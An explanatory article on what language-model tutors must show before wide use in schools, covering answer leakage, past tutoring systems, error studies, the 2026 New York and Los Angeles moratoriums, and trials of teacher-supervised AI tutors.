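# Safety and reliability requirements for language-model tutors used at scale

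## What tutoring software does and why mistakes in it matter

Tutoring software gives a learner one-to-one practice. It sets problems, responds to each step the learner takes and offers help when the learner gets stuck. Software that does this without a teacher having to step in is called an intelligent tutoring system. Researchers have built tutoring programs since about 1970, and for most of that time the programs used material that people had written beforehand. In newer language-model tutors, a generative language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, composes each reply during the conversation, so one product can tutor in almost any school subject. In most set-ups, this also means that nobody reads a reply before the learner does. Companies, schools and governments disagree about what a developer has to show before large numbers of learners, many of them children, use such a tutor.

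*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku et al., 2026), a set of test cases for AI tutors, describes a student who has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and asks, "Is x = 2?" The tutor could prompt the student to substitute 2 for x. The student would get 11 instead of 20, find the mistake alone, and have a way to check the next attempt. The tutor could also reply "No, x = 5" and show how to subtract 5 to get 3x = 15, then divide by 3. *SAFETUTORS* classes this second reply as unsafe, even though every step is correct, because it leaves the student nothing to work out.

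A teaching strategy is the plan for choosing at each turn whether to ask, hint, explain, correct or give the answer. Answer leakage means giving away an answer, or a decisive step, that the strategy leaves for the learner to find. Giving the full solution is sometimes acceptable. A student on the sixth failed attempt may well need it, and older tutoring systems also allowed for it.

### Tutors written by hand

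*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes tutoring systems as two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop picks the next problem. The inner loop runs once for each step the student takes within a problem, and it can mark the step, comment on a particular error or hint at what to do next. For 3x + 5 = 20, the steps would be the lines the student types, first 3x = 15 and then x = 5. Software that only marks the final answer has no inner loop, and VanLehn does not count it as an intelligent tutoring system.

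To mark a line, the program needs its own way of solving the problem. Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson (1997), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, give one of the rules from the algebra tutor they built with the Pittsburgh schools: if the goal is to solve for X and the equation has the form aX = b, then divide both sides by a. That rule covers the move from 3x = 15 to x = 5, and another would cover subtracting the 5. As the student works, the program compares each line with the lines its rules can produce, a procedure known as model tracing. If the student types x = 2, which no rule produces, the program rejects it. The Pittsburgh tutor did not try to diagnose the misconception behind a wrong line. It left the student to think, and on request it gave advice at three levels: a reminder of the goal, a general description of how to reach it, and the exact action to take.

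VanLehn gives a sequence of hints for 2 + 3x = 20, an equation much like the running example, 3x + 5 = 20. For the running example, the first hint would point out that x has to stand alone, a later one would explain that this means subtracting 5 from both sides, and the last, which he calls the "bottom-out" hint, would tell the student to enter 3x = 20 − 5. An author who expected a particular mistake, such as adding the 3 and the 5 to get 8x = 20, could also write a message for that mistake.

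Students soon learned to click straight through to the bottom-out hint, which contained the answer. Designers responded by deducting points for each hint requested or by delaying the last hint. Answer leakage is therefore older than language models, but designers of the older systems knew exactly which message contained the answer and could restrict access to it.

The outer loop relies on a learner model, the system's estimate of what a particular student knows, misunderstands or needs. The classic way to keep one comes from Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, list the four numbers it uses for each skill: the probability that the student knew the skill at the start, the probability of learning it at each attempt, the probability of guessing right without knowing it, and the probability of slipping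 up despite knowing it. After a correct answer the program updates its estimate by Bayes' rule:

P(knows, given a correct answer) = P(knows) × (1 − slip) ÷ [P(knows) × (1 − slip) + (1 − P(knows)) × guess]

It then adds a little for the chance that the attempt itself taught the skill. Suppose the skill is subtracting the same number from both sides, with a starting estimate of 0.40, a guess rate of 0.20, and slip and learning rates of 0.10 each (invented but plausible values). One correct answer raises the estimate to about 0.78, while one wrong answer lowers it to about 0.17. Three correct answers in a row raise it to 0.99, above the widely used mastery cut-off of 0.95, so the program moves on to the next skill. Zhang and colleagues note that newer methods predict students' answers better, but this one remains in wide use because teachers can understand what it reports.

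*Example-tracing Tutors*, a review from the mid-2010s by Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, cites earlier estimates that each hour of instruction in a tutoring program took 200 to 300 hours to develop. A 40-hour course would therefore take 8,000 to 12,000 hours, or four to six years of one person's full-time work. Their own authoring tools reduced the ratio to between 50 and 100 hours by removing the programming. An author demonstrates each acceptable solution on screen, the tool records it as a path in a graph, and the author then attaches hints to the steps and messages to the expected errors. A template feature turns one finished problem into many by swapping the numbers. The author still has to foresee every reasonable route to the answer, which is practical only where the routes do not branch too much, so the method suits linear equations but not an essay on the causes of a war. A course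 also needs many problems. VanLehn estimates that a tutor that adapts its choice of problem to the student may need 500 for one semester.

VanLehn concluded in a later review, *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, that one class of these systems is about as effective as human tutors. Yet Corbett and colleagues admitted in 1997 that intelligent tutoring had made little difference to education at large. They blamed the expense and, even more, artificial-intelligence researchers' habit of judging a tutor by how much student behaviour it could interpret. Only about one paper in forty at the field's two most recent conferences at the time had compared students' performance with a tutor to that in another learning environment.

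### The 2023 study that set out the conditions

A language model could remove the cost of writing hints by generating them itself. *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* (Macina et al., 2023) tested how well the models of the time could do this, and gave what is probably the first clear statement of what this kind of tutor has to get right.

They defined the task as writing the teacher's next turn. The model receives the conversation so far and any teaching material, such as a grammar rule. In the easier version, it also receives the move to make, such as a hint or a correction, and only has to put it into words. In the harder version, which is closer to real use, it has to choose the move as well. With the algebra student, the model would be told to give a hint about x = 2 in the easier version. In the harder one, it would have to decide whether to give a hint, a correction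 or the answer.

The team used two collections of language lessons. In CIMA, crowd workers played teacher and student and translated short English phrases, such as "in front of the blue tree", into Italian. Its teachers have five possible moves: hint, open-ended question, correction, confirmation and "other". The Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus records real teachers giving one-to-one English lessons online. It has 23 categories of teacher move, and an average of 68 turns precede each teacher reply, compared with fewer than five in CIMA.

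BART-base, a language model from 2020, scored 71.2 at predicting the teacher's next move on CIMA and 21.8 on the chatroom lessons. Part of that gap exists because CIMA has five possible moves and the chatroom lessons have 23, so random guessing would score about 20 on the first and about 4 on the second. But a tutor that chooses a different move from an experienced teacher on nearly four turns in five is not following that teacher's strategy. The model also favoured the most common moves and asked too few follow-up questions.

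BART-base seems to have had much less trouble carrying out a move it was given than deciding which move to make. When Macina and colleagues used a classifier to check whether each reply made the intended move, BART-base scored 81.0 and the human-written replies 78.3. The classifier was itself a BART-base model, which may have inflated the model's score.

For a more realistic test, two expert speakers of Italian reworded the student's side of 20 CIMA conversations and labelled the faults in the model's replies. They found errors of understanding in 45% of the conversations and errors of teaching in 10%. In one error of understanding, the student gave a correct translation, and the model replied "Almost" and told the student to try again. In one error of teaching, the model gave away the right answer. The experts rated half of the conversations good. With only 20 conversations, the true rate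 of errors of understanding could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. But this was the easy dataset, with five moves and a handful of prepositions to teach.

The study also found that automatic scores, which compare a model's reply with the one the human teacher wrote, correlated only weakly with human raters' judgements, at 0.26 at most. The human-written replies in CIMA were also rated poorly on whether they gave the student room to think, so a model that imitated them perfectly would be a mediocre tutor.

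BART and T5, another model in the comparison, have long been superseded. A late-2025 comparison with human tutors was titled *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025). But the types of failure have persisted. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers configure for their own classes, still checks whether bots affirm wrong answers or mark correct ones wrong.

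Macina and colleagues concluded that before generative models are deployed as tutors on a larger scale, they need a sound teaching strategy and controllability, meaning how reliably a developer or teacher can make the tutor keep to that strategy. In their ethics statement, they add trust, bias and privacy. These conditions still apply because none of them depends on a particular kind of model. However, Macina and colleagues set no thresholds, and they leave open how controllable a tutor must be and who should measure it. Much of the present disagreement is about these two questions.

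### Why tutoring is a high-stakes use

Macina and colleagues call automatic tutoring a "high-stake setting" that can do significant harm if developers deploy it without care. They give the reasons in the ethics statement and also worry about fairness, because a system that treats learners as data points may overlook the social and economic barriers some of them face, fail those learners, and give the rest a further advantage. Additional reasons, drawn from other research and the ordinary facts of schooling, concern the learner's position.

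Students are poorly placed to catch a tutor's mistakes because they ask about things they don't already know. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, inserted factual errors into a statistics chatbot's replies and gave learners an online textbook, web search and a small bonus for each problem reported. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Some checked a reply only when it clashed with what they already believed, which is little help to a beginner. Algebra mistakes are easier to catch because a student can quickly substitute an answer such as x = 2 back into the equation, but most explanations have no such test. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined model-written feedback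 on statistics exams, distinguishes errors that students can easily spot from convincing but wrong explanations that "silently" teach a false concept, and predicts that the second kind will do more lasting harm.

Many of the learners are also minors, and the law requires them to be in school. An adult who distrusts a chatbot can stop using it, but a pupil whose teacher has assigned work on it usually cannot, and may be too young to see a reason to stop. Schools have used tutoring software this way, and VanLehn reports that high-school classes typically spent two days a week on the Algebra Cognitive Tutor.

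Wrong ideas are hard to remove once a student holds them. *Persistent and Pernicious* (Booth, Barbieri and colleagues, 2014) followed algebra students through a school year and found that certain errors, made at certain points in the course, were associated with poor mathematics achievement. *An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience* reviews work since 2010 indicating that science instruction neither erases nor transforms a misconception, which survives alongside the correct idea. Most of this evidence concerns ideas that students form themselves, often from everyday experience, such as the belief that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. It does not establish that students hold a tutor's false statement as firmly. A tutor that confirms a misconception the student already holds is more worrying, since the student then has both experience and authority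 as reasons to believe it.

A human tutor who misunderstands how to divide fractions misleads only their own pupils. One chatbot can serve a very large number of students at once, which is the main attraction of the technology, but it also means that a flaw in the underlying model reaches all of them. If a million pupils each receive 20 replies in a week and 1% of the replies contain an error, that makes 200,000 wrong replies, many of them probably wrong in the same way. Tutoring software with hand-written hints also gave a bad hint to every student who asked for it, but an editor could read all the hints before release, and correcting one hint fixed that hint for everybody. A correction to a language model also reaches every user at once, but nobody can read all its possible replies beforehand, and a change that fixes one fault can alter replies that were fine before.

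## The case for wide use now and the case for waiting

Wide use could bring good teaching, as well as any fault in the tutor, to a million pupils, and most arguments for it start from how few pupils have a tutor at all. If a human tutor earns $30 an hour (an invented but plausible wage) and sees each pupil for three half-hour sessions a week over a 36-week school year, each pupil gets 54 hours of tutoring for $1,620. For 600,000 pupils, roughly the number in New York City's public schools up to 8th grade, the wages alone come to about $970 million a year. The city would also need 36,000 tutors, if each spends 25 hours a week with pupils. Khan Academy, a non-profit, has sold its language-model tutor, Khanmigo, to families for $4 a month.

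### The argument from access

In *AI Tutors*, Bailey and Warner (2024) debated a prediction by Khan Academy's founder, Salman Khan, that AI will give every student an affordable personal tutor. John Bailey, a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, agreed with Khan. He argued that the printing press and the internet spread information but left readers to work out how to apply it, whereas a language model can also supply that expertise. A textbook can show how to solve 3x + 5 = 20, but it cannot respond to a pupil who thinks x is 2. Older tutoring software, such as the algebra tutors, could respond, but only in subjects for which somebody had written the rules and hints. Bailey admits that educators have heard such promises for decades, and compares their experience to Charlie Brown trying to kick a football that Lucy always pulls away. He has also taken part in early-access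 and safety-testing programmes for several AI companies, so he knows the products well but is not an independent observer. John Warner, a newspaper columnist, dismissed the talk of AI tutoring as hype.

The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA school tests, makes a similar case from outside the industry. It calls generative AI "the first real opportunity to provide every learner with an excellent education" and warns that treating digital safety as an absolute leads to "paralysis". Schools already give small children blunt scissors and keep chemistry labs locked until students have had training, and the OECD wants AI to be introduced in the same gradual way.

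Its conditions are strict, however. For younger pupils, they require strong filters and rule out chatbots that pose as friends. They also bar companies from training commercial models on classroom conversations and require "no long-term memory", which, read literally, would stop a tutor from keeping a learner model from one month to the next.

According to the same commentary, generative AI "came in through the Wi-Fi" without schools choosing to adopt it. The best argument for acting now is probably that pupils whose school turns down a tutor will not each get a patient human teacher instead. Many of them will paste 3x + 5 = 20 into a general chatbot at home and copy out x = 5. A purpose-built tutor that gave a hint eight times in ten and revealed the answer the other two would be much worse than a good teacher, but it might still be better than what those pupils do now.

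Business leaders add an argument about jobs. Gioino (2026) reports in *Mamdani to New York City kids* that more than 250 chief executives, including those of Microsoft and IBM, signed an open letter calling for mandatory computer science and AI education in every American high school. That is a different proposal from AI tutoring, since a school could easily teach students how AI works without using AI to teach them other subjects. The investor Bill Ackman does argue for AI tutoring, and he promotes Alpha School, a private network that uses AI-driven software to fit academic lessons into two hours a day. Alpha says its students rank in the top 1 to 2% nationally, but its New York campus charges close to $65,000 a year and the network does not have to report results to the state. Families who can pay that much differ from others in many ways that affect test scores, so Alpha's results are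 weak evidence of what the software would do for pupils who have no other tutor.

### Programmes and products already in use

Several governments have decided not to wait. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which has OpenAI as a partner, started in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in the 10th and 11th grades. El Salvador announced in December 2025 that it would bring Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to more than a million public-school pupils within two years. The British government said in January 2026 that it wanted AI tutoring tools ready for schools by the end of 2027, for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. These figures come from announcements, and a pupil with an account may hardly use it. The governments are also taking quite different risks, since Estonia began with pupils of about 16, while El Salvador's plan covers a whole public school system.

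Khan Academy counted roughly 700,000 pupils and teachers using Khanmigo in its US partner school districts in the 2024–25 school year. At least 37 states have issued AI guidance for schools, according to ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026), and most districts have avoided outright bans.

OpenAI added study mode to its general chatbot, ChatGPT, in July 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August. Both modes build a teaching strategy into a product pupils already have, and are meant to respond to homework questions with hints and further questions. But a pupil who wants the answer can switch the mode off. A version controlled by a school could remove that option, which is one advantage of an official tutor over a consumer one. Controllability, meaning how well a product keeps to its teaching strategy while the mode is on, is a separate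 issue.

### The argument for waiting

Kamar Samuels, the chancellor of New York City's public schools, stated the opposing view at a press conference on September 2, 2026, in one of its clearest forms (*Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). He said children learn by getting a hard problem wrong, trying again and getting it right, and that this struggle "isn't a flaw in the system — it is learning". One of his examples was an eighth grader learning to find x. The broader worry is that a child who gets help at every difficulty may never acquire the habit of staying with a problem.

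The concern about losing productive struggle counts heavily against a tutor that replies "No, x = 5", but much less against one that asks the pupil to put 2 into the equation and see what comes out, since that pupil still has to struggle. Samuels would not accept this distinction, because he said that no app, chatbot or algorithm can replicate productive struggle. That is a claim about every possible tutor, so tests of today's products can't settle it. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that nobody should count on a tutor to preserve the struggle until someone has shown that it does so with children of the age it will teach.

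Opponents also expect some harms to show late, and they usually compare AI tutors to mobile phones. State senator Jabari Brisport, a former maths teacher, said at the same event that New York had "more than a decade of evidence" when it banned phones in schools, and that he was glad not to be waiting a decade again. Leonie Haimson of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy had made much the same point in April to Fortune, the magazine that published Gioino's report. The comparison shows that a school system can be slow to respond to a harm, but not that AI tutors are harmful. A phone that distracts a pupil during a lesson is also rather different from software that is part of the lesson.

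Another objection is that students may be made to use these tools. City council member Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were talking into AI programs to learn to read. He said the parents, the teachers and the principal at the school all objected. If he is right, neither the families nor the school had an effective way to refuse. Sandra Martinez Roe, a Los Angeles parent, told Education Week (2026) that AI is "not properly vetted" and that she wanted the district to spend its money on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants.

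*Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson's petition to the mayor on behalf of the New York coalition, asks the city to stop new contracts and suspend student-facing products while it works out how to assess them. Some of the evidence it cites is weak for this purpose. For instance, it cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which students who wrote an essay with AI showed less brain activity. The participants were adults using a general chatbot to write, which is very different from a child getting hints on an equation. The petition also objects to the electricity and water that data centres consume. No trial of a tutor could answer that objection, so some signatories would presumably oppose even a tutor that worked.

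### New York and Los Angeles in September 2026

Both cities had tried a ban before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York did the same in January 2023 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). By May 2023, New York's then chancellor, David Banks, wanted to embrace the technology, and by August Los Angeles was considering a looser policy.

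In March 2026 New York City published draft guidance that sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green. Almost all student use was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. Parents objected strongly. In April more than 250 doctors, child-development experts and advocacy organisations called for a five-year moratorium, and 29 of the 51 City Council members signed a letter in June asking for a pause. According to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026), the council members complained that the guidance had not sufficiently involved parents and teachers or dealt with student privacy. Kamar Samuels conceded that the draft had "missed the mark" and shelved it. In July he asked principals to stop buying educational software until the final version was ready, which Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) described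 as the city's most concrete step so far.

Much of the pressure for the moratorium came from the AI Moratorium for NYC Schools (AIM), a coalition of parents, teachers and students that formed in the autumn of 2025 and wanted a two-year pause. MORE-UFT, a caucus within the teachers' union that belongs to the coalition, counted more than 4,000 signatures on the coalition's petition. Hidalgo (2026) attributes the moratorium to parents ("Parents forced this") in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, a guide to the policy from the civic technology group BetaNYC.

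On September 2, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year ban on student-facing generative AI from 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through 8th grade (*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of the school system. Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or confidant, are banned in every grade. The city also said it would drop more than 38 programs or switch off their AI features. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade.

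High schools can apply for five pilots, which together can include at most 50,000 students. Edia, a maths program that guides students step by step and prompts them to explain their reasoning, is the most similar to the tutors discussed here. Students may use it for 20 minutes a week, under teacher supervision and never for homework. The policy exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities and tools for students who are learning English. These exemptions reflect the access argument in cases where software gives a child something the school cannot otherwise provide. But the examples officials gave were eye-tracking software for typing and a translation app, neither of which is a tutor.

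Later the same day, Los Angeles went further. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that school board members learned at a committee meeting that senior administrators had already barred all students from using generative AI on district devices. The administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a screen-time policy the board had passed in June. Board member Nick Melvoin did not object to the decision but expressed "some discomfort" that the board had not made it. Parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens had come to demand a moratorium and learned that one was already in place. It affects an estimated 378,000 students for the 2026–27 school year. Before the moratorium, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after completing lessons in digital citizenship, a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive.

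In October, Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) published the list of products that New York considers in breach of its policy. Some of the companies say their products do not belong on the list, which includes a chatbot that the Education Department developed itself. AIM for NYC has started a second petition, *Cancel the High School Pilots*, which says that high-school students "are not guinea pigs for big tech". *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* (Koumpilova, 2026) reports that a parents' group asked school board candidates there to pledge support for a ban that would cover teachers as well as students. *The fight over screens in schools has no political home — yet* (Altavena, 2026) found candidates from both parties backing limits on AI and screen time before the November midterm elections.

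New York's coalition of students, parents, educators and outside experts is due to recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027. Mamdani has said the city may extend or amend the moratorium after its first year.

### What a school ban leaves out

A school ban does not stop pupils from using AI on their own phones or on laptops at home. When a reporter pointed out that students use AI at home to cheat, Samuels answered that the city would support teachers in dealing with outside use. He also stressed the school system's conversations with parents, and said the phone ban had started useful ones about managing students at home. Los Angeles has no policy yet for devices it does not own, although it can track AI use on them when a student logs in with a school account. Even inside school, a complete ban is hard to carry out because companies are building AI into a growing range of ordinary software,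 as Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*.

For a 14-year-old, the likely effect of the New York policy is less AI in class and about the same amount at home, where no teacher can see it. That is a real drawback of waiting if the school would otherwise have offered something better. The case for wide use depends, though, on a school tutor replacing some of the unsupervised use. Suppose a pupil spends 60 minutes a week with a general chatbot, and the school adds 60 minutes with a purpose-built tutor. If the pupil then drops the chatbot, total time stays the same and its quality probably improves. If the pupil cuts the chatbot by only 10 minutes, most of the copying continues and the school has added 50 minutes of AI to the week. The tutor should then be compared with ordinary lessons or homework, which the added minutes mostly replace. Advocates of wide use rarely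 say which outcome they expect, though a school could measure which one occurs.

The argument is also weaker for younger children. Many 16-year-olds use chatbots on their own, but far fewer six-year-olds probably do, so for most of them a tutor at school would be their first regular contact with the technology rather than a safer substitute for chatbots they already use. This supports New York's split between younger and older pupils, though the cutoff at 8th grade is debatable. Eighth graders are about 13, the age at which Los Angeles used to let pupils start.

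Opponents also reply that a school is not obliged to endorse chatbots just because children already use them badly at home. A school that assigns a tutor tells pupils that they can trust it, brings in children who would never have opened a chatbot, and takes on responsibility for the tutor's answers. This seems right, and it means the school needs a better reason than "they use it anyway", but evidence that a particular tutor helps pupils learn would be such a reason.

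### Who has to prove what

Mamdani places the burden of proof on the supplier. He said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes the research as mixed, with some studies finding that personalised AI tutors improve learning. Distrust of company-funded studies is reasonable, but if suppliers must provide the proof and the studies they pay for don't count, either a public body has to fund the trials or suppliers have to pay for trials they don't control.

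Defenders of wide use can answer that schools seldom ask textbook publishers for a trial, so requiring one for language-model tutors holds new technology to a special standard. But a teacher can read a textbook before the class does. A language-model tutor writes its replies as students use it, so schools need some other kind of evidence about it.

Delay has a cost too, and a simple calculation shows where the two sides part. Let p be the probability that a tutor helps pupils, B the benefit over a year if it does, and H the harm if it does not. Ignoring anything that people might learn by waiting, a school should start now if

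p × B > (1 − p) × H

If p is 0.6, the school should start as long as the harm is less than one and a half times the benefit. Someone who thinks a bad tutor wastes a few lessons before the school drops it will put H well below that. Haimson and Samuels fear harm to the way children learn to think, which a school could not easily repair, so their H is far larger and they would wait even if the tutor were more likely than not to help. The two sides could agree on the average test result and still disagree about starting, because much of their dispute is about how severe the harm could be and whether it can be undone.

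The case for waiting a year is stronger if the year produces evidence, but New York's plan will provide little evidence about the younger children whom the moratorium protects, because all five pilots are in high schools. An Edia student will get 12 hours of practice, at 20 minutes a week for 36 weeks, so if the pilot finds no effect, the reason may be too little practice. Schools apply to take part, so participants may differ from other schools from the start. The report is due about seven months into the school year, which is too soon to detect harms that take years to appear, like those that opponents associate with phones. The coalition's two years would also be too short.

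The city also does not yet have a test of how well a supplier's product teaches. The September announcement promised that reviews of school technology would consider its effect on teaching. But New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* explains that the approval process currently checks only data privacy and security, and that the city still has to build the capacity to judge instructional effectiveness. For the pilots, it is developing a "limited evaluation plan". Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, said that officials should "start at the source", with the products they buy, and not leave schools to work out afterwards whether their software complies, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The city can do some of this through its purchasing. Mamdani's education adviser, Ailish Brady, said that any product whose AI features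 cannot be turned off will be removed from schools entirely. That gives companies that want to keep such a large customer a reason to add a switch, which would let schools refuse an AI tutor but would not help them judge how well it teaches.

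## The case for keeping a human tutor in charge

A school that cannot predict what a language-model tutor will write can have somebody read each reply before the pupil does, or give the pupil a human tutor whom the model advises. Both are strict forms of human supervision, in which a person can approve, change or stop the tutor's messages. People who favour them usually accept that a language model can help with teaching, but they want a person to be responsible for each message, or at least for each pupil. Somebody who knows the subject can then stop a mistake, and the school knows whom to ask about it afterwards.

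The fullest recent statement of this view is *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), from the National Student Support Accelerator. The Accelerator is a Stanford University centre that studies "high-impact" tutoring, which means regular sessions during the school day with the same trained tutor and at most four pupils at a time. It ranks types of tutoring by how much human contact the pupil has. Human tutors come first, with or without AI help in the background, followed by AI tutors with a human overseer, and then AI tutors on their own, whose effectiveness it calls "unknown". It reasons that pupils attend and make an effort partly because of the tutor. In Washington, DC, for example, pupils were 7% less likely to be absent on days when they had a tutoring session. Susanna Loeb, the centre's executive director, says in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that no solid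 research shows AI tutoring can work at scale in the US.

Getting pupils to use an AI tutor at all is a problem. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two randomised trials in which elementary pupils had session time set aside for an AI reading program. Nearly half of those left to use it alone never did. Working with an in-person tutor who focused on keeping them engaged raised pupils' average use by one to four minutes a week, but their reading did not improve. Encouragement alone may therefore not be enough. The two arrangements below give the human tutor much more to do.

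### The model drafts and a tutor approves

Eedi, a British maths platform, sets multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matches a common misconception. In 2025 it worked with Google to test a supervised AI tutor in schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (McKee, Groot and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Suppose a pupil picks x = 2 for 3x + 5 = 20. The platform alerts a tutor on call and sends the question, the wrong answer and the likely misconception to LearnLM, a Google model with extra training for teaching. LearnLM has instructions to ask one short question at a time and not to give the answer, so it might draft "What do you get if you put 2 in for x?" The tutor can send the draft, edit it or write something else, but must revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own. The pupil replies and the model drafts again,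 until the pupil has corrected the mistake or wants to leave.

The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a pre-written hint after a mistake and the other 74 to get a tutor. For each tutoring session, the platform chose at random between a human working alone and a human supervising LearnLM. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs, and the pupil's screen looked the same either way.

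LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts. Tutors sent 74.4% of them unedited, or 76.4% counting those with only one or two characters changed, nearly always to delete or change an emoji. They edited or replaced 926 drafts, and 44.3% of those changes were about pace. The model tended to keep asking pupils to explain answers they had already got right. One tutor described the typical reaction as "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 19.5% of the changes adjusted the tone, because LearnLM lacked context such as the fact that the tutor had helped the pupil twice before.

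A further 33.6% of the changes made a message clearer or more accurate. This is the second-largest group, at about 310 messages or one draft in twelve, but it appears only in an appendix to the paper. Few of these drafts were false. In one unclear draft, the model's question was what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context", and the tutor replaced it with a question about how many students were in the class. A teacher can easily rewrite an unclear question, but a pupil who is already confused may not recover from it as easily.

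The pupils' success rates, adjusted for how well they had done before the trial, were as follows.

| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one right answer later in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row attracted the most attention because it suggests that pupils learned more from supervised LearnLM than from an experienced teacher. The difference is 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so the two could be equal, or the human tutors could be slightly better. McKee and colleagues put the probability that the LearnLM sessions were better at 93.6%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 704 sessions came from at most 74 pupils, and the analysis, as they describe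 it, adjusts for each pupil's earlier performance but not for other similarities between the same pupil's sessions. Pupils also answered the test question on the same day as the tutoring.

According to Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Bibi Groot, who co-led the trial, thinks the gap arose because the human tutors tended to spot and fix the misconception as fast as they could, while the model made pupils look for it themselves. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the model's advantage came from a teaching strategy that people can learn too. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching from the drafts, which may have narrowed the gap during the trial.

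The trial results don't show how LearnLM would perform alone, because a qualified teacher read every message before pupils saw it and changed a quarter of them. *Research Notes*, a summary of recent tutoring trials on a Stanford website, nevertheless takes the results to suggest that AI "can function as a reliable instructional tool on its own". In December 2026 Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* announced a study that found AI maths teaching fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. The supervising teachers may have contributed to the success of the LearnLM sessions, but the trial can't show how much because it had no unsupervised group.

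The safety result has a similar limit. After the trial, tutors reviewed only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or replaced, and found nothing harmful but five factual errors. One draft had 2 instead of 3 in a question about the highest common factor of 6 and 9, another told a pupil who had chosen "Impossible" that the choice was "Certain", and a third contained a stray word of Chinese. The paper gives the error rate as 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts, but the review mostly counted mistakes that somebody had already caught. Tutors checked the other 2,691 drafts only during live chats, so any errors they missed are absent from the count. Five is therefore a minimum, and how much a clean audit can prove is a separate statistical question.

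### A human teaches and the model advises

In the second arrangement, the pupil talks only to a person. Tutor CoPilot, which Stanford researchers built with the tutoring company FEV Tutor, adds a button to the tutor's side of a text chat. The tutor can press it when, for example, a pupil makes a mistake. The software then replaces the names with placeholders, sends the lesson topic and the ten latest messages to OpenAI's GPT-4, and shows the tutor three possible replies. Each uses a different strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for another version, pick a different strategy or ignore the suggestions. The researchers based the model's instructions on recordings of experienced teachers thinking aloud about how to respond to a mistake.

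In the first pilot, the suggestions took more than 30 seconds to appear. This frustrated the tutors, and the team had to fix the delay before the main trial.

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomised tutors rather than pupils, because FEV matched each pupil with whichever tutor was free. Between March and May 2024, 783 tutors, 388 with the button and 395 without, taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 in a southern US school district. All the pupils had qualified for tutoring by scoring below grade level. The main measure was the exit ticket, a short quiz that pupils take without help and must pass before the next lesson.

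Pupils passed the exit ticket in 62% of sessions with tutors without the button and 66% of sessions with tutors who had it. Tutors who had the button used it in about 29% of their sessions. If it made no difference in the other sessions, the gain in the sessions where tutors used it was about 14 points.

The gain was largest for the tutors whom FEV had rated lowest. Their pupils' pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, which matched or beat the rate for the best-rated tutors without the button. A review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, concludes that AI advice can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors. This seems likely, since an expert has less to gain from expert suggestions. But in the trial, the gain for the lowest-rated third of tutors was about 6 points larger than for the highest-rated third, with a standard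 error of 3.6, so chance could explain the difference. Loeb also co-wrote both the trial and the review, and Rose Wang, the trial's joint first author, worked part-time for FEV while building the tool.

The researchers also used software to compare the tutors' messages. When tutors had the Tutor CoPilot button, the odds that a message asked the pupil to explain something were about 10% higher, and the odds of generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!" were about 9% lower. Human tutors also gave away answers, and those with the button did so slightly less often, but this difference was not statistically significant.

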